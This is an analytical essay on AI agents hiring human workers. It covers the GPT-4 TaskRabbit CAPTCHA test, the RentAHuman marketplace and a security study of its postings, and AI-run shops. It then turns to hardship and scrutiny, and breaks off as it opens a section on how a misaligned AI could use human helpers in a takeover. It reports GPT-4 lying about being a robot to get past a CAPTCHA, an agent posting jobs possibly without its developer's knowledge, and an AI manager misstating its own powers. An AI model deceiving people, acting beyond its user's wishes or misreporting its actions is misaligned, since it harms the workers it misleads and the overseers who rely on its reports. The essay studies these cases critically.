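When an AI agent posts a job, it is often hard to tell whether the AI or a person decided to hire someone. The first widely reported case was in 2023, and the AI had more human help than the headlines suggested.

### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the research group ARC Evals tested whether the model could get a person to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. Vice reported that GPT-4 "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human in the physical world".

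*The TaskRabbit example*, which contains ARC Evals' own log, shows how much the researchers contributed. They told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it the false name Mary Brown, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model could not use a browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text.

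The model wrote the advert, which offered $20 and explained what 2Captcha does. A worker created the account in under half an hour. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with the reasoning that the TaskRabbit worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker with a screenshot. When it then needed help with another puzzle, the worker asked, half joking, whether "Mary" was a robot.

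The model wrote the answer itself. It reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the CAPTCHA, and the model left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

The pseudonymous critic thinkingaides points out in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that the worker had already finished the original job when the question came up, and argues that the researcher should have stopped there. The complaint is reasonable as a criticism of how the press told the story, but it does not change where the lie came from. ARC Evals says it allowed this kind of help to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, and later stopped helping agents that got stuck.

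The worker's side of the exchange got less attention. The advert was for an account that solves CAPTCHAs, an odd thing for a human customer to need, and the worker accepted it without asking why. The worker later asked the right question, but the customer lied and the worker had no way to check. The log contains no evidence that the worker came from a collapsed economy.

### How RentAHuman works

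GPT-4 had to pass as a human customer on TaskRabbit, but the RentAHuman marketplace advertises AI agents as its customers. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built RentAHuman in a day and a half, largely by having AI write the code, and launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

Workers on RentAHuman create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A customer can connect an AI agent to the site through an API, which lets one program send instructions to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI models access to outside tools. The agent can then search the profiles and book somebody, or post a task, called a bounty, and wait for people to apply. A single bounty can offer places to hundreds of workers. People can also post bounties through the website.

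RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow while the worker does the task and sends proof, such as a photograph. The requester then reviews the proof and releases the money. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, workers received stablecoins at launch. This could suit Venezuelan annotators who already had digital wallets.

Many of the first tasks were stunts. An AI called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. But another task was to collect a registered package from a post office. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, drawing on a Forbes report, lists package pickups that require identification and documents that need a handwritten signature. Workers who take these jobs act for the requester under their own names, in addition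 to doing the physical work.

The company has since moved towards more conventional business. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes work such as recording household chores to train robots, photographing the insides of shops and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. These are claims by the company, which had a team of three.

### What 303 postings asked for

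The most detailed independent evidence comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February 2026, the two researchers downloaded all 303 bounties then visible on RentAHuman, which dated from the site's first weeks. Identifiers attached to the postings showed that 204 had come through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The study attributes the last two groups, 99 postings or 33 per cent of the total, to programmatic channels.

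The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars each. More than a third of the postings paid under $10. The $25 median covers all kinds of postings, although the study's abstract presents it as the median price of abusive jobs.

Each researcher separately judged which postings were relevant to security. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then sorted the suspicious postings into six classes of abuse.

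| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with location data |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Unspecified help with login codes |
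| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The classes add up to 35 abusive postings, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 when they test a set of simple filters. Abusive postings could therefore make up from about a ninth to a sixth of the total.

Some of these jobs were dishonest. One requester wanted a software engineer to pass interviews and attend daily meetings using another person's professional profile. Another wanted someone to find and approach a named person in San Francisco, and required skill in searching public information. A person could have posted either job, and the interview job came through the website, so a person probably wrote that one.

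Other postings sound much less sinister. Seven of the 12 in the reconnaissance class asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also flagged a request from an account called "Clawdia" for someone to meet a person outside a venue in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They argue that a requester could use the same method to find out whether staff are present at a sensitive site, and that the worker could not distinguish such a request from a harmless one. This is a real problem, similar to the one facing Premise contributors who photographed fields. But the misuse is hypothetical, and the study's largest class of abuse depends heavily on such possibilities.

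### Was an AI doing the hiring?

The 99 postings may include jobs that people initiated. *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an article in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, concludes from the figure that AI agents seem to be initiating about a third of the jobs. But a person can write an advert and send it through an API with a short script that involves no AI. Use of MCP is stronger evidence of an AI agent, since MCP's main purpose is to connect AI models to tools. Even then, somebody may have told the model exactly what to post and approved the wording.

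Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties, a median of 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of which was "Claude". Several accounts reused the same template. Some postings told workers to submit results to web addresses that appeared to feed directly into software. Probably nobody typed all this by hand. However, a script working through a list would leave the same traces, and so would a person who asked a chatbot for 20 adverts and posted them all at once.

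Some submission addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed such a link would have reached their own device. The study treats these addresses as evidence of a "closed-loop" system that collected answers without human review. They do suggest that software generated the posting, but they also suggest that nobody had checked whether a worker could use the link, so the system may have been broken.

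The count can also miss AI agents, because an agent that operates a web browser would appear among the 204 postings from the website. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call their 33 per cent a lower bound. That is right for automated posting but not for autonomous AI, since the number of postings in which an AI system itself decided to hire somebody could be anywhere from zero to well over 99.

Settling the question would require evidence about who set the goal and who chose hiring as a way to reach it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, define autonomy as sustained control in which a system selects and revises its own actions under authority delegated to it. They warn that the existence of an interface doesn't prove that a system uses it reliably. An identifier on a bounty shows only which interface the requester used, though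 the operator's logs might show more about the decision to hire.

An account named "Cursor Agent", after a coding tool, posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor and possibly without the developer's knowledge. This is the closest the study comes to showing an AI system acting beyond its user's wishes. Another account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and explained, "I need a body." Both may have been AI agents acting on their own, but a developer could have deliberately delegated the first account's jobs, and a person could have written the second account's post as a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar say they cannot rule out a human behind the MCP sessions. They describe misaligned agents as only "partially observed", and their clearest examples of abuse are by people.

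Workers had even less information, because RentAHuman marked 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. The label appears to be a default setting, so it probably reflects careless design rather than lies by individual requesters. Workers presumably won't be shocked to have an AI requester, since the site is advertised as a way to work for AI, but the label does not tell them whether they have one or who is responsible for it.

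### Profiles and paid jobs

RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents in its first week, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By the time of Mehta and Deshkumar's study, it claimed 539,000 workers. In early December 2026, it claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage. If these numbers are comparable, about two thirds of the sign-ups came in the first three weeks, and sign-ups then slowed sharply.

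A profile takes little effort to create and does not show that its owner has ever worked. The homepage's headline figures include the number of publications that have featured the company but not the number of jobs completed.

The site's early count of bounties was also misleading. Financial Express reported 11,009, and Mehta and Deshkumar later saw 12,049 on the homepage, which is exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 postings they downloaded. A request for 500 people to follow a social media account therefore seems to have counted as 500 bounties. The number of distinct jobs was probably in the hundreds, and the site had about 45 registered workers for every place.

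Requesters had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4 per cent. The study reports that 97.4 per cent of bounties were filled or partly filled, but that figure equals 295 filled places divided by 303 postings. One of its tables shows 168 postings still open and 50 cancelled. Another gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent, which would mean about 96 filled places.

The number of applications also differs between the text (50,953) and a table (29,953). The smaller number is safer to use because it equals the sum of the three channels and fits the table's conversion rates. Even the smaller number means about 100 applications for every filled place.

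A filled place did not guarantee payment, and workers could do the job without ever being accepted. One of the researchers tested the process by applying for a bounty, following an Instagram page as requested and sending a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no filled places, and they suspect that requesters routinely took free work and disappeared. One test is not enough to establish this, since some requesters may have given up or paid people outside the site. But it does show a weakness in the escrow system, which protects workers only after the requester has accepted them.

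A WIRED reporter who applied for several tasks also earned nothing, according to Banyan Hill. All this evidence comes from the site's early days, and the site may well be busier now. The founder says on the Y Combinator page that monthly revenue reached $20,000 within two weeks, but does not say how much workers earned.

AI agents have also struggled to hire people on Upwork, an established freelance marketplace. In an interview for *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Hayden Brown, who runs the company, said clients' AI agents had been trying to open accounts and post jobs for work they could not do themselves. She said there were few of these agents, and that they were "not very good at it" because they did not understand the work well enough.

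Brown gave no figures and has a commercial interest in the subject, since Upwork sells a service that pairs freelancers with AI agents, but she expects demand from AI clients to grow, so she has no obvious reason to play down their abilities. A bigger problem is that she could describe only the agents Upwork had noticed, and one that wrote a sensible advert and paid on time might have looked like any other client. Her comments date from March 2026, and newer models may describe a job more clearly.

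### Who the workers are

RentAHuman's workforce could include many people in crisis-hit countries or very few. The company says its profiles list more than 100 countries but gives no breakdown by country on its homepage, and there appears to be no independent survey of its workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar's country figures cannot fill this gap, because they describe the locations attached to tasks. The postings covered 46 countries, most often the United States (36 postings), Pakistan (15) and Canada (seven). A task listed in Pakistan might attract Pakistani workers, or its requester might live there. Nearly 92 per cent of the postings also allowed remote work, so the worker could have been anywhere.

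The few early users who have been publicly described were not obviously desperate. The Decoder reported that the first night's sign-ups included an OnlyFans model and the chief executive of an AI start-up. Liteplo had promoted the site heavily on X, where it probably attracted many people who were curious about AI and did not plan to live on the earnings. The News International mentioned reports that only a small number of users had connected a wallet, which they needed to get paid.

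Profiles include a location, so somebody with access to them could count how many people claim to live in Venezuela or Syria. That count would mainly show how many people had created profiles. It would be more useful to know how many of them had applied for work and which jobs they had accepted.

Distance also limits which workers a requester can use for physical tasks. A requester who needs something photographed in San Francisco has to hire someone there, even if someone in Caracas would do it for less. The study counts 14 on-site postings and gives their share as 8.3 per cent, although 14 out of 303 is 4.6 per cent. On either figure, most postings on this marketplace for physical work were for jobs that people could do from home.

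### Businesses with AI managers

The best evidence that an AI system can recruit staff comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses and has been open about using one to hire people. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. In a statement quoted by Blooloop, the company says Luna posted job adverts, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

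Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. Pirate Wires reports three hires and quotes one, a part-time worker who had been there since the opening. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his AI supervisor as "a damn near non-entity".

He clearly knew that he was working under an AI, and he and his colleagues had a named company to turn to if they were not paid. His comments do not show when he found out, or what Luna told applicants about itself during the interviews. An applicant who learned only on the first day that Luna was an AI would still have been much better informed than an Appen annotator who had only a client ID.

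It is harder to tell how independently Luna manages the staff, because its claims about its own powers are unreliable. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, states that no human approved its changes to employees' schedules beforehand, and describes Luna reporting a broken checkout tool to "the Board". PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, reports that Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which a human legally had to sign. Luna also told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not.

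Luna dismissed an employee. According to The Next Web, it first spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training, and acted only after a reminder of its own rules. By then, the shop had made some sales but no profit.

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by another AI agent, Mona. Fortune reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened CVs, held phone interviews and made job offers without human help. It has been less successful at running the kitchen. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf to show customers Mona's strangest purchases.

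These trials show that an AI agent can carry out the steps of recruitment when a company provides money, premises and a legal identity. They are much weaker evidence that an agent could do the same in secret, because Andon Labs publicised the experiments and took legal responsibility for the shop's staff. The staff could also see their AI manager's mistakes and point them out.

The closest of these cases to an AI agent recruiting in a collapsed economy seems to have been an accident. PYMNTS reports that Luna had trouble with the country drop-down menu on a contractor website and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan.

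## Does hardship make people check less?

Hardship could make people check an employer less, because someone with no other income gives up a lot by refusing a bad job. It could also make them check more, because someone with no savings suffers more when a job goes wrong. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates when each effect is stronger and helps to sort the evidence.

### When checking is worth the trouble

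A worker is offered a job that pays w dollars. If she refuses, she gets her outside option, worth b. With probability q the employer is harmful, and she still gets paid but suffers harm worth L. Before accepting, she can check who the employer is. Checking takes time or money worth c to her, and it exposes a harmful employer with probability d. The model excludes false alarms and assumes that she would take the job if she could not check.

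Checking changes the outcome only if the employer is harmful and she finds out, which has a probability of q × d. She then refuses the job and gets b, instead of accepting it and ending up with w − L. Her gain from finding out is b − (w − L), which is the same as L − (w − b). Checking therefore pays only if:

q × d × (L − (w − b)) > c

Hardship lowers b, the income a worker would have if she refused the job, so it increases w − b, the income she gives up by refusing. The more she gives up, the less she gains from discovering that she ought to refuse.

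Suppose the job pays $200, one employer in ten is harmful, and checking costs $8.

| Worker's situation | Outside option (b) | Harm (L) | Chance of exposure (d) | Value of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has other work | $150 | $300 | 0.5 | $12.50 | Yes |
| Has almost no other income | $10 | $300 | 0.5 | $5.50 | No |
| Has almost no other income and no savings | $10 | $600 | 0.5 | $20.50 | Yes |
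| Cannot trace the employer, rich or poor | Any | Any | 0 | $0 | No |

With harm fixed at $300, the worker stops checking once her outside option falls below $60. But hardship may also increase the harm, since a worker without savings may miss the rent if her account is frozen. If that doubles the harm to $600, the poorest worker has more reason to check than the one with other work had at $300. In the model, whether hardship reduces checking therefore depends on whether it raises the cost of refusing more than the cost of being wrong.

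Whether hardship reduces checking also depends on how opaque the employer is. The two workers who each face $300 of harm both skip the check if it exposes fewer than 32 per cent of harmful employers, and both check if it exposes more than about 73 per cent. Hardship affects whether they check only between those figures, so it may explain very little about people who see only a client ID.

Poor workers can also end up with more bad employers without checking any less. Suppose that nobody can trace the employer and that one in five employers is harmful. The job is worth $140 on average, after allowing for the harm. The worker with $150 of other income turns it down, and the one with $10 takes it. An outsider who saw only who took the job might conclude that poverty had made the poorer worker careless, although neither worker had checked anything.

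If the harm is small enough compared with the income at stake, the value of checking is negative even before counting its cost. With an outside option of $10 and harm of $150, the worker would take the $200 job even if she knew the employer was harmful. The man who took a job in Shwe Kokko after learning what it was may have been in this position. If so, another source of income might have changed his mind, but more information about the employer would not have.

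The model's biggest omission is harm to other people. If a worker's labels help to aim a weapon, the harm falls mostly on somebody else, and it affects her decision only as far as she cares about it. Fatma plainly cared. The last row of the table includes both workers who don't care and workers who care but cannot find out.

### More unemployment, more online workers

Researchers have measured fairly well how the number of people seeking online work changes when their other options get worse. Horton studied a falling currency. *Unemployment and Worker Participation in the Gig Economy* (Huang, Burtch and colleagues, 2020) combined official unemployment figures for US counties with residents' activity on a leading online labour market. A 1 per cent increase in county unemployment, presumably meaning one percentage point, was associated with a 21.8 per cent increase in the number of residents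 actively working on the platform. Residents also bid for more projects. The link was stronger in counties with better internet access and younger, more educated populations.

That is an association, and something else could have changed along with unemployment. Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues (2023), in *Unemployment and online labor*, tried harder to isolate the cause. They used internal records on American workers from 2011 to 2015 from Microworkers.com, a platform for tasks that take from a few seconds to 20 minutes. They compared changes within commuting zones, the areas where people both live and work, and allowed for nationwide shocks. They also used an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of the change in unemployment that comes from a source unlikely to affect online work except through unemployment.

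A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment led to 11.4 per cent more new registrations and 9.6 per cent more new active users. The number of existing users who were active did not increase significantly. Much of the extra work took place during normal working hours, which suggests that people were replacing jobs they had lost. Unlike the freelancers Huang and colleagues studied, the newcomers came disproportionately from areas with few college graduates. Microtasks demand fewer skills than freelance projects, so a downturn probably sends different people to each.

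The arrival of newcomers may reduce checking more than any change in a person's character. A new worker doesn't know which requesters have a bad reputation or where other workers compare notes, so checking is harder for her. A downturn that brings in newcomers could therefore make the workforce less careful overall, even if each individual checked as much as before. Laitenberger and colleagues found that very few of the newcomers stayed, so many would have left before they learned. This is an inference from who joined, since neither study recorded what people did to check a requester.

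Even in normal times, a worker who refuses an online job usually gives up more than the least pay they would have accepted. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) estimated employers' demand, checked the result against a survey, and concluded that wages include significant markups over workers' costs, even on platforms with far more job seekers than jobs. Competition does not remove these markups because employers have trouble searching through applicants and workers differ enough that they do not all compete directly. A worker outside a crisis therefore also has a reason to accept an offer without looking too closely, though a collapse could make that reason much stronger.

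Governments and aid agencies often provide jobs for high-risk men because they believe that peaceful work will keep the men away from violence, which amounts to raising b. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, tested this belief in a field experiment in Liberia, where the alternatives included mercenary work. Such an experiment can show whether men with a better income are less willing to fight for pay, but it reveals little about how carefully they check an employer, because a man who joins a militia already knows roughly what the job is.

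### What higher pay does

In the model, raising pay by a dollar has the same effect as cutting outside income by a dollar, because only the gap between them matters. If the worker with $150 of outside income were offered $340 instead of $200, she would give up $190 by refusing, as much as the worker with $10 does. With harm of $300, checking would be worth $5.50 to either of them, and both would skip it. So experiments that vary pay can serve as a rough substitute for experiments that vary hardship, which nobody could ethically impose.

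Online workers respond weakly to pay. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) estimated the elasticity of labour supply on Amazon Mechanical Turk at around 0.1, meaning that a requester who raised pay by 10 per cent would attract only about 1 per cent more labour.

The 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues describes the two quite different ways they reached this figure. One used records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks, collected from the site between 2014 and 2017. If better pay attracts workers, well-paid batches should disappear sooner, but a well-paid task may also be longer or more unpleasant. To account for this, the team used machine learning to predict pay and time to completion from the task's wording, size and other features. They then compared the variation in pay and completion time that the predictions had not explained. This gave an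 elasticity of about 0.08.

The team also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In three of them, different workers browsing the site saw different pay for the same task, and the elasticity ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. In the other two, researchers offered a random bonus to people who had already accepted a task and could choose to do more. These workers responded somewhat more, with elasticities of 0.1 to 0.5.

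Because workers respond weakly to pay, a hidden employer could pay badly and lose few of them, but it would gain little by offering a generous sum to fill a job quickly. The result is less informative about scrutiny because it has at least two possible explanations. Workers may strongly prefer particular tasks, or they may find it too much effort to work out which task is best. Dube and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe both. If effort is the explanation, some workers are already skipping checks on matters as basic as pay.

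Hardship seems to make pay matter more. Laitenberger and colleagues also found a weak response to pay in general, but a stronger one when unemployment was high. This fits the idea that people with less to fall back on are easier to attract with money, but it does not show that they check less carefully who is offering it.

### Paying people to take an unexplained risk

One experiment comes closer to the subject by paying people to ignore a well-known safety rule. In *It's all about the Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2012) asked people to download and run a program on their home computers without explaining what it did. The program was harmless, but participants could not tell. The researchers raised the payment each week. At one cent, 22 per cent of the people who viewed the task ran the program.

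Help Net Security's *Would you run potentially malicious programs in return for a dollar?* reports that the share of people who ran the program passed 40 per cent when the payment reached a dollar. More people took the risk for more money, as the model predicts. But the share only roughly doubled while the payment rose a hundredfold. That is an elasticity of a little over 0.1, close to what Dube and colleagues found for ordinary tasks. Many people were already willing to run the program for one cent, and probably few of them did so because they needed the cent.

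Trust may explain much of it. The advert on Mechanical Turk led people to believe they were helping a research project called the "CMU Distributed Computing Project". The project was fictitious, but a worker who recognised the initials of Carnegie Mellon University might reasonably have expected a university not to infect her computer. The experiment therefore measures how many people accept an unexplained risk from an employer that sounds respectable. We can't tell from it how many would accept the same risk from an anonymous employer, or whether anyone looked the project up first.

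Very high pay can also make workers more careful. *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) describes over sixty hours spent reading Mechanical Turk workers' forums and reports that many workers were suspicious of new requesters and of tasks that paid well. In the model, suspicion raises q. If the worker with $10 of other income, facing $300 of harm, came to believe that one employer in five was harmful instead of one in ten, checking would be worth $11 to her, and she would do it despite her poverty. Scam-compound recruiters who adjust the salaries they promise to look realistic seem to have understood that very high pay makes workers suspicious.

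Lawmakers worry about the opposite reaction. Many countries limit payment for taking part in research, donating eggs or acting as a surrogate, partly out of fear of "undue inducement", the idea that a payment can harm people by distorting their decisions. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) describes this idea as influential but empirically untested.

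Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022), in *Who Opts In*, ran a laboratory study in which participants could learn about a transaction before accepting or refusing it, with real money at stake. Higher payments disproportionately attracted people who found it hard to learn about the transaction, and also changed how any given person gathered information. Both effects made people more likely to end up with a worse result than they had expected.

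This result is the best support for the mechanism in the model because it concerns the decision to gather information as well as the decision to accept. Ambuehl and colleagues based their predictions on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of knowing more against the effort of finding out. Under this theory, a person who learns less when the payment rises may be acting rationally. But the participants were learning about a transaction in an experiment, and the result does not depend on an employer's identity. Applying it to a worker in Caracas also requires assuming that a fall in her other income affects her in the same way as a rise in pay.

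Even if higher pay doesn't change anyone's behaviour, it can leave a hidden employer with a less careful workforce if it attracts people who find it harder to learn about the job. Language could have this effect in a collapsed economy. A worker who reads instructions through Google Translate will find it harder to investigate a foreign company than a native speaker, however much she wants to know.

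### Nepali migrants and the risk of dying abroad

Many policymakers believe that poor people accept work without checking it. Shrestha (2020), in *Get Rich or Die Tryin’*, quotes an expert on Nepali migration who said of the migrants, "They go without asking questions." More than 7 per cent of Nepal's working-age men leave to work abroad in a given year, many of them in Malaysia and the Persian Gulf. They usually find jobs through a local agent, often from their own village, who is paid only if they go. Nepal is poor but had not suffered a collapse like Venezuela's, so the study is evidence more about poverty than about crisis.

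In January 2015, Shrestha's team interviewed 3,319 men who had just applied for passports in Kathmandu and planned to work in one of these countries. On average they had 7.5 years of schooling. The team used a random number generator to choose what to tell each man about his chosen destination. A third received no information on wages, a third saw a high figure from 2013, and a third saw a lower one from 2010. The team separately assigned information on deaths in the same way. Men who received it saw how many migrants from one Nepali district had died in that country the previous year, for either a district with many deaths or one with few. All the figures were true.

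The interviewers then asked each man what range of wages and death rates he thought possible. A device split each range into five parts, and he divided ten tokens among them to show how likely he thought each part was. This gave a fuller picture of his beliefs than a single guess would have.

Men who had never worked abroad overestimated their earnings. They expected to earn about $12,300 from one trip, 26 per cent more than men who had been before. They also overestimated the danger. The median first-time migrant put the death rate at eight times the true figure, and the median experienced migrant put it at more than four times.

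First-time migrants who saw a low number of deaths lowered their estimate of the death rate by 26 per cent compared with men who received no information. Three months later they were 7 percentage points more likely to have left. Those who saw wage figures expected to earn 6 to 9 per cent less, and were 5 to 6 points less likely to have left. These effects are large, at about 30 per cent of the migration rate among men who received no information. Experienced migrants who saw the wage figures did not change how much they expected to earn, presumably because they already knew what the work paid.

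Shrestha estimates from these changes that a 10 per cent rise in the expected death rate reduces migration by about 8 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in expected earnings increases it by about 11 per cent, though this second estimate is not statistically significant. The results also imply that these men trade money against the risk of death at a rate within the usual range for developing countries. This rate is very imprecisely estimated, but it does not support the view that they accept unusually little money for risking their lives.

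Migrants also react to news outside the experiment. Shrestha (2019) found in *Death scares* that after migrants from a Nepali district died in a particular country, fewer people left that district for that country in the following months. Prices and the kinds of jobs on offer did not change, so the most likely explanation is that people heard about the deaths and became more afraid.

These findings weaken OHCHR's claim that economic pressure consistently overrides awareness, because men who badly wanted to work abroad changed their plans after reading a small card. The findings do not refute the claim, since a warning about deaths in Malaysia may be easier to believe than one about an employer who has just conducted a friendly interview. Giving men more accurate information about deaths also led more of them to leave, so better information does not always make people more cautious.

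The experiment is weaker evidence about whether poor people look for such information, because Shrestha's team gave it to the men at the passport office, where checking took almost no effort. In the model, anyone would check under those conditions as long as refusing remained a real possibility. The men may have been mistaken earlier because they had not tried to find out, or because they had tried and got their information from agents with a reason to exaggerate wages and from newspapers that reported deaths but not how many migrants survived. Shrestha also measured beliefs about whole countries, so a man could learn a lot from the card and still know nothing about his future employer.

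Hardship might also affect judgement. Someone worrying about food may find it harder to concentrate on a contract, which would raise c, the cost of checking, even for a simple check. If c rose from $8 to $13, the worker with $150 of other income would stop checking too. The Nepali results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this idea, because poor men with little schooling took in the figures and adjusted their plans in the expected direction. But the experiment had no richer group for comparison and did not vary how worried the men were about money, so it could have missed a small loss of concentration.

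### Proxies in rich countries

Even in rich countries whose economies have not collapsed, people will act for an employer they cannot identify. Americans have served as human proxies for North Korean IT workers by hosting their computers. The workers offered $25 to film their identity documents were also in the United States.

These cases show that national collapse is not necessary, but hardship may still matter, because people can be broke in a rich country. Laitenberger and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which about a third of workers on two microtask platforms, Mechanical Turk and Crowdflower, had been unemployed before they started. They also cite a study of bank accounts that found people turning to online platforms after losing income. An American who has just lost her job may have worse alternatives than a Venezuelan engineer with regular clients.

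Comparing acceptance rates would help. If the same offer went to a thousand people in Ohio and a thousand in Caracas, a large difference in acceptance would suggest that collapse matters, but it would not show whether the people who accepted had checked less. Criminal cases and press reports cannot provide these rates because they rarely count the people who said no.

Location also limits how far crisis-hit workers can replace workers elsewhere, whether a hidden employer needs a physical errand done or an address to borrow. Crisis-hit workers offer that employer an advantage only when they can do the task where they are, or when the employer can use anyone's name.

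### Has anyone measured scrutiny directly?

No study seems to have measured how hardship changes the effort people put into identifying an employer. Studies of unemployment measure how many people seek work, and studies of pay measure how many accept it. Shrestha measured beliefs about risk and the decisions that followed. Ambuehl and colleagues measured information-gathering, but in a laboratory transaction. Any conclusion from these results about whether workers in a crisis look up requesters is an inference.

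*Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024) gives some direct evidence of what workers want to know. Researchers asked gig workers to help design tools for sousveillance, which means watching people who have more power. The participants found it hard to tell genuine gigs from scams. Seven imagined a tool that would show the requester's company, previous gigs and reviews from other workers. This resembles Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters.

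Others doubted that reviews would be enough. One worker pointed out that nobody could be sure a review was genuine and unpaid. Another had been underpaid by a requester with a five-star rating and blamed the stigma against giving lower ratings. Both wanted to check the quality of the information as well as the requester. In the model's terms, they were complaining that d was low even for people who tried to check.

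*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed 207 MTurk workers. The paper warns that spammers and phishers could misuse knowledge of what makes workers trust a requester, because workers who feel that trust are more likely to hand over personal information or accept an unusual payment scheme. The respondents all lived in the United States. They were the first 207 people to see the task, so the survey probably overrepresents those who use the site most. It also relied on what workers said about trust, so it cannot show whether they searched for a company's name online.

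A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could post a harmless task with a link to information about the requester, vary the pay at random, and record who opens the link. They could include a mildly off-putting detail to see who leaves after reading it. Comparing people with better and worse alternatives would show whether those with worse ones open the link less often, or open it just as often but stay despite what they read.

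The test would still have to separate the effects of hardship from those of experience, language and the cost of internet access. Researchers could partly do this by following the same workers before and after a currency crash, much as Horton did with Russians. They would also need a requester that didn't sound like a university, to avoid measuring trust in universities again.

### Comparing the cases

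The cases of hidden employers cannot replace such a test, but they do show how many other things change along with hardship.

| Case | Hardship | Opacity | Deception | Coercion | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan annotators | Severe | High; many saw only a client ID | Little evidence about clients | No force, but a suspended worker could lose earnings | Workers checked the pay and warned one another about clients |
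| Syrian annotators at Humans in the Loop | Severe | High for workers, lower for managers | None shown | No force, but the law in Lebanon barred refugees from most jobs | The company |
| People recruited into scam compounds | Common, but some had reasonable jobs | High; the advertised employer was often false | Most were deceived | Captivity and violence after arrival | Some applicants, who received false confirmation |
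| Premise contributors | Varied; some lived in war zones | High; the app did not name customers | Disputed | None reported | Premise, by its own account; contributors judged the danger |
| Sabotage recruits in Europe | Common, but nobody has published a count | Varied; some knew that Russia was paying | Some clients used false identities | Little evidence | Rarely recorded |
| The TaskRabbit worker | Unknown | High | GPT-4 lied about being a robot | None | The worker asked, but could not verify the answer |
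| RentAHuman workers | Unknown | High; almost every posting carried the label "human" | Some requesters took work without paying | None reported | Rarely recorded |
| Staff at Andon Market | Unknown | Low; a named company employed them | None shown | None reported | Not recorded, but the company took legal responsibility |

None of these cases combines severe hardship with a requester whom workers could easily look up. Kauffman could look up GeoHIVE by name, but she was working in the United States. Crisis-hit workers' failure to identify an employer is therefore poor evidence that they did not care who it was, and will remain so until someone studies such workers when they can see the requester's name.

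## What a misaligned AI would gain from crisis-hit workers

An AI system that runs on a server has no body, so writers who think a misaligned AI could overpower humanity have to explain how it would act in the physical world. They usually answer that people would help it, some of them unknowingly, but they say much less about which people would do so.

### Human helpers in the takeover arguments

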